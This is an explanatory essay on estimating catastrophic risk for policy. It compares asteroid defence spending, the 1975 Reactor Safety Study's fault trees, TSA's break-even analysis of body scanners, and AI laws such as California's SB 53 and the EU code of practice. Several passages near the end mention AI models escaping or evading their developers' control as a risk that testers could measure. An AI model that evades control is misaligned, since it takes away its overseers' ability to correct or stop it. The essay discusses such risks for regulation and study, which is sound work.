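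The pattern might not continue, so astronomers also count asteroids in space. No survey finds all of them, but astronomers can estimate how many they have missed by checking what share of the asteroids found in a new search are already in the catalogue. If nine in ten are, the catalogue is probably about 90% complete. They then use the number of asteroids and their orbits to calculate how often one should hit the Earth.

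The Yale economist Judith Chevalier uses NASA's estimates of asteroid risk in a comment on Jones's spending model (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). Each year there is about a 1 in 20,000 chance of an impact that could destroy a city, and a 1 in 700,000 chance of an impact by an asteroid about a kilometre wide, which might bring down civilisation. The second figure is close to what the simple extrapolation gives.

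Astronomers can also replace the average with a probability for a particular asteroid. In February 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3%, before further observations showed that it would miss. Researchers have no comparable way to track an approaching AI catastrophe.

### $9 per person

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, at least 90% of nearby asteroids 140 metres wide or more, but it provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless one. Large impacts were no more likely in 2015 than in 2005, so a change in probability can't explain the timing of the funding.

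Chevalier worked out what value the US government had in effect placed on each American life. She took the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact and added 2% of the chance of a city-destroying one, because the United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. The total is about 2.4 in a million per year. She guessed that the programme had halved this risk, which over ten years removes 12 in a million. The cost was about $3 billion, or $9 for each of 340 million Americans, so the implied value of a life is

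$9 ÷ 0.000012 = $750,000.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million she uses as Jones's benchmark. On these figures, the United States spends far less on asteroids than his method recommends, even though the probability is not seriously disputed.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the calculation treats every impact on the United States as if it would kill all Americans. If a civilisation-threatening asteroid would instead kill a quarter of them, and one that destroyed an American city would kill a million people, the $9 reduces each person's risk of death by only about 1.8 in a million, which implies a value of about $5 million per life. Astronomers had also found more than 90% of the kilometre-wide asteroids before 2015, so there was less risk left to remove, which raises the value further. On the other hand, a method of deflecting asteroids should be useful for much longer than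 ten years, which lowers it. Even with a good estimate of how often asteroids hit, it is still uncertain how many people they would kill and what the programme achieved.

Chevalier considers two explanations for low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a great deal but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Lack of support for the programme probably isn't the reason, since only 9% of adults in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She expects the difficulty of judging probabilities to be worse for AI, because voters can't tell whether a government is spending enough when the probability is subjective.

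A country that deflects an asteroid also protects countries that paid nothing. By Chevalier's estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and the rest of the world spends very little. Countries could rely on other countries' AI safety research in the same way. They might also respond to American limits on AI by speeding up their own development, which would raise the risk again. Jones's model leaves out both problems because it has a single representative person deciding for everyone.

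### A reactor accident, one component at a time

In the early 1970s, American regulators wanted to know how likely a major nuclear accident was, but no commercial reactor had ever had one. They recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he proposed calculating the probability from the failure rates of a reactor's components. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser to the regulators, was persuaded but worried about whether they should attempt it.

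Rasmussen's team used fault trees. An engineer starts with an event to avoid, such as losing the water that cools the reactor's core, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both are needed to cause the event, and adds them if either is enough (for small probabilities). Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts.

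The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If a fire or a maintenance error disables both pumps once in 1,000 attempts, they will fail together 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. An engineer who overlooks the shared cause can badly underestimate the risk even when the failure rate of each pump is known perfectly.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. After critics attacked the study, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz et al., 1978) that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the study had greatly understated the margins of error.

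In a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said the reviewers had praised the method, and agreed that the findings might be right even though nobody could check them. But according to a 1979 NRC announcement, the reviewers also found that Rasmussen's team had evaded some sound criticism and that the executive summary had lent itself to misuse in public debate.

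Defenders of the study disagreed with its critics about whether it had overstated or understated the risk, but they largely accepted that its margins of error were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and found that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

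In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable, according to a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International. It did not shut down the reactors, because its safety rules had never depended on that estimate. *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, a letter in which the NRC's advisers defended risk assessment in 2000, describes how the rules developed. Regulators in the 1950s and 1960s knew they were very uncertain about accidents, so they required measures both to prevent accidents and to limit the damage if prevention failed.

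### What the accidents showed

About ten weeks after NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The 1975 study had reported that small leaks and human error could contribute more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. After the accident, engineers took fault trees more seriously, even though NRC had just disowned the study's headline figure.

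The accident was weaker evidence about that figure. American power reactors had by then run for a total of roughly 500 years. At 1 in 20,000 per year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5%, so the accident was a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. But these reactors have now run for a total of roughly 5,000 years with no other core melt, and the chance of at least one in that time is about 22%, which is unremarkable. One accident in that period is statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per year, so half a century of operation has not shown whether Rasmussen's figure was right to within a factor of ten.

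The worldwide record looks worse. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and five had suffered a core melt, including three at Fukushima in Japan that year. That is about one melt per 2,900 years of reactor operation, seven times the rate the study estimated. The comparison is rough because the study covered American reactors, and the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a very different design. All three Fukushima cores melted because a tsunami flooded the backup power supply, so counting them as three independent accidents would repeat the mistake with the two pumps.

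Engineers could use the reactor fault trees to decide which weaknesses to fix first, but the fault trees weren't good enough for telling the public how safe reactors were. A ranking can still be right when the probabilities are far off, as long as the errors affect every item about equally. An economist who puts an extinction probability into a spending model, however, needs the actual value.

Even a ranking would be harder to produce for AI. Rasmussen had operating data for valves and pumps and knew how a reactor's parts fitted together. Growiec and Prettner's four steps to an AI catastrophe resemble a fault tree, but nobody has failure rates for any of them.

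### How many bombings must a scanner prevent?

US agencies often have to justify a rule without being able to estimate its benefits. In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget recommends a break-even analysis when an agency can't put a value on an important benefit. This analysis is like the ones for AI safety spending, but it solves for the unknown benefit instead of the extinction probability.

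The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, used break-even analysis to assess its body scanners. The scanners can find plastic explosives under a passenger's clothes, which metal detectors can't. TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts the cost of the scanners at about $205 million a year. The agency then estimated the cost of a bomber destroying an aircraft and killing everyone on board, valuing each life at $9.1 million.

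| Aircraft | Cost of a successful attack | Scanners break even if they prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | 5.25 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | 13.6 years |
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | 23.5 years |

TSA never estimated how many attacks the scanners would prevent. That depends on how often someone would try, how often the attempt would succeed without scanners, and how often scanners would stop it. Suppose that without scanners a bomber would destroy a plane once every ten years, and that scanners would stop half of these attacks. The scanners would then prevent one attack every 20 years, which is enough to justify their cost if the plane is an A380 but not if it is either of the other two planes. The A380 is a very large plane that airlines typically use for international flights, so assuming that an attack on a domestic flight would destroy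 one favors the scanners.

The agency listed four bomb plots between 2001 and 2012 as evidence of the threat. All four failed, and scanners at American airports would have done little to stop them. The men who tried to set off a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009 both boarded in Europe. The 2010 bombs were in printer cartridges, which passenger scanners don't examine. The 2012 plot involved another underwear bomb. These plots show that terrorists wanted to bomb aircraft with explosives that a metal detector would miss, but they provide little evidence of how many attacks the scanners prevented.

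TSA also left out indirect costs, such as the harm to the economy if people became afraid to fly. If those costs came to $50 billion, the scanners would break even by preventing one attack about every 250 years, whichever aircraft was involved. The analysis therefore depends on both a guess about the aftermath of an attack and a judgement about how often attacks would occur.

The break-even analysis came too late to affect the decision to install the scanners. TSA began installing them in 2008 and proposed the rule in 2013 only because a court had ordered it to consult the public. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the agency's supporting analysis had no break-even test. TSA added one to the final rule in 2016, but about two thirds of the programme's ten-year cost had already been spent by the end of 2014.

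Break-even analysis still had some value, because TSA had to publish figures that a sceptic could dispute. Someone who thinks that scanners prevent one bombing a century can see from those figures that the direct losses avoided don't justify the scanners. But an agency can complete a break-even analysis without saying whether it thinks the true figure is above or below the threshold.

### The guidance in force in 2026

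President Biden's OMB replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4 in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and restore the old one (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Agencies therefore use the 2003 version again, which is the source of TSA's break-even test. It also allows an agency to postpone a decision while it collects better data, with the warning that delay has costs too.

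The same order would also make a new AI safety rule harder to issue, because it tells agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and limits the total cost of new regulations without considering their benefits. A rule could pass a break-even test easily and still exceed an agency's limit. The order exempts rules that concern military, national security or homeland security functions, so an AI rule might be exempt if the government issued it on those grounds.

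Officials can also treat unmeasured benefits differently depending on which policy those benefits favour. The Regulatory Review reports that a recent OMB memo encouraged agencies to emphasise hard-to-quantify benefits of deregulation. Yet according to Arnold & Porter, EPA cited uncertainty as its reason to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of certain air rules, although it would still quantify the cuts in emissions. If uncertainty is a reason to leave a benefit out of the dollar total, that should apply whether the benefit comes from repealing a rule or keeping it. Otherwise, officials can decide the result by choosing what to count, before anyone estimates a probability.

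### AI laws that set thresholds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates catastrophic AI risk without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of extinction. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which must explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose such a risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

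The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of danger, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. By setting the threshold at 50 people, legislators avoided deciding how likely extinction is. But "material" still implies that some risks are too unlikely to matter, and the law doesn't specify the probability below which a risk is no longer material.

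The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have gone further than SB 53 by forbidding companies to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It specified no probability either, but a court might have had to decide whether a particular risk was unreasonable. SB 53 leaves much of that judgement to the company, which sets its own thresholds, and gives outsiders a chance to criticise it.

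The European Union comes closer to asking for a probability. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk from the most capable models, including loss of control over a model. They may give a percentage range, a score, or a word such as "unlikely". Hickman's complaint about words applies here, since two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means 10% and the other means one in a million.

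The code also has companies sort risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance which are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin in case their tests understate a model's abilities. The size of the margin depends on how likely they think that is.

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely they are to cause incidents such as a loss of control. Testers could measure how often a system tries to evade control in an experiment, but they would still have to judge how often it would succeed in the real world and how much harm would result.

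### The probabilities inside a threshold

A computing threshold resembles the 140-metre limit that Congress set for asteroids. Officials use both to decide what to watch, and neither includes a probability. But astronomers know roughly how often a 140-metre asteroid hits and how much damage it does. Nobody has similar estimates for AI models at a given level of computing power, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing. Regulators who watch only models trained with more than 10^26 operations are assuming that smaller ones are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that assumption may become less reliable every year.

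Capability thresholds are closer to the danger, but they also depend on assumptions about people. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If ten groups a year used such a model to attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% a year. Safeguards that stopped nine groups in ten would reduce it to about 1%. If the company releases the model with these safeguards, it is accepting that 1% risk, whether or not it has calculated it. If a hundred groups tried, the same safeguards would leave a risk of about 10%.

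Test results need interpretation too. Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) = 3.2%.

If the company had started at 50%, the same result would have left a 23% chance. Two companies could therefore run identical tests and both report that their models were below the threshold, but have very different reasons for confidence. A regulator that sees only the result can't tell them apart, so it would need to ask how often the test misses the ability and how likely each company thought the ability was before testing.
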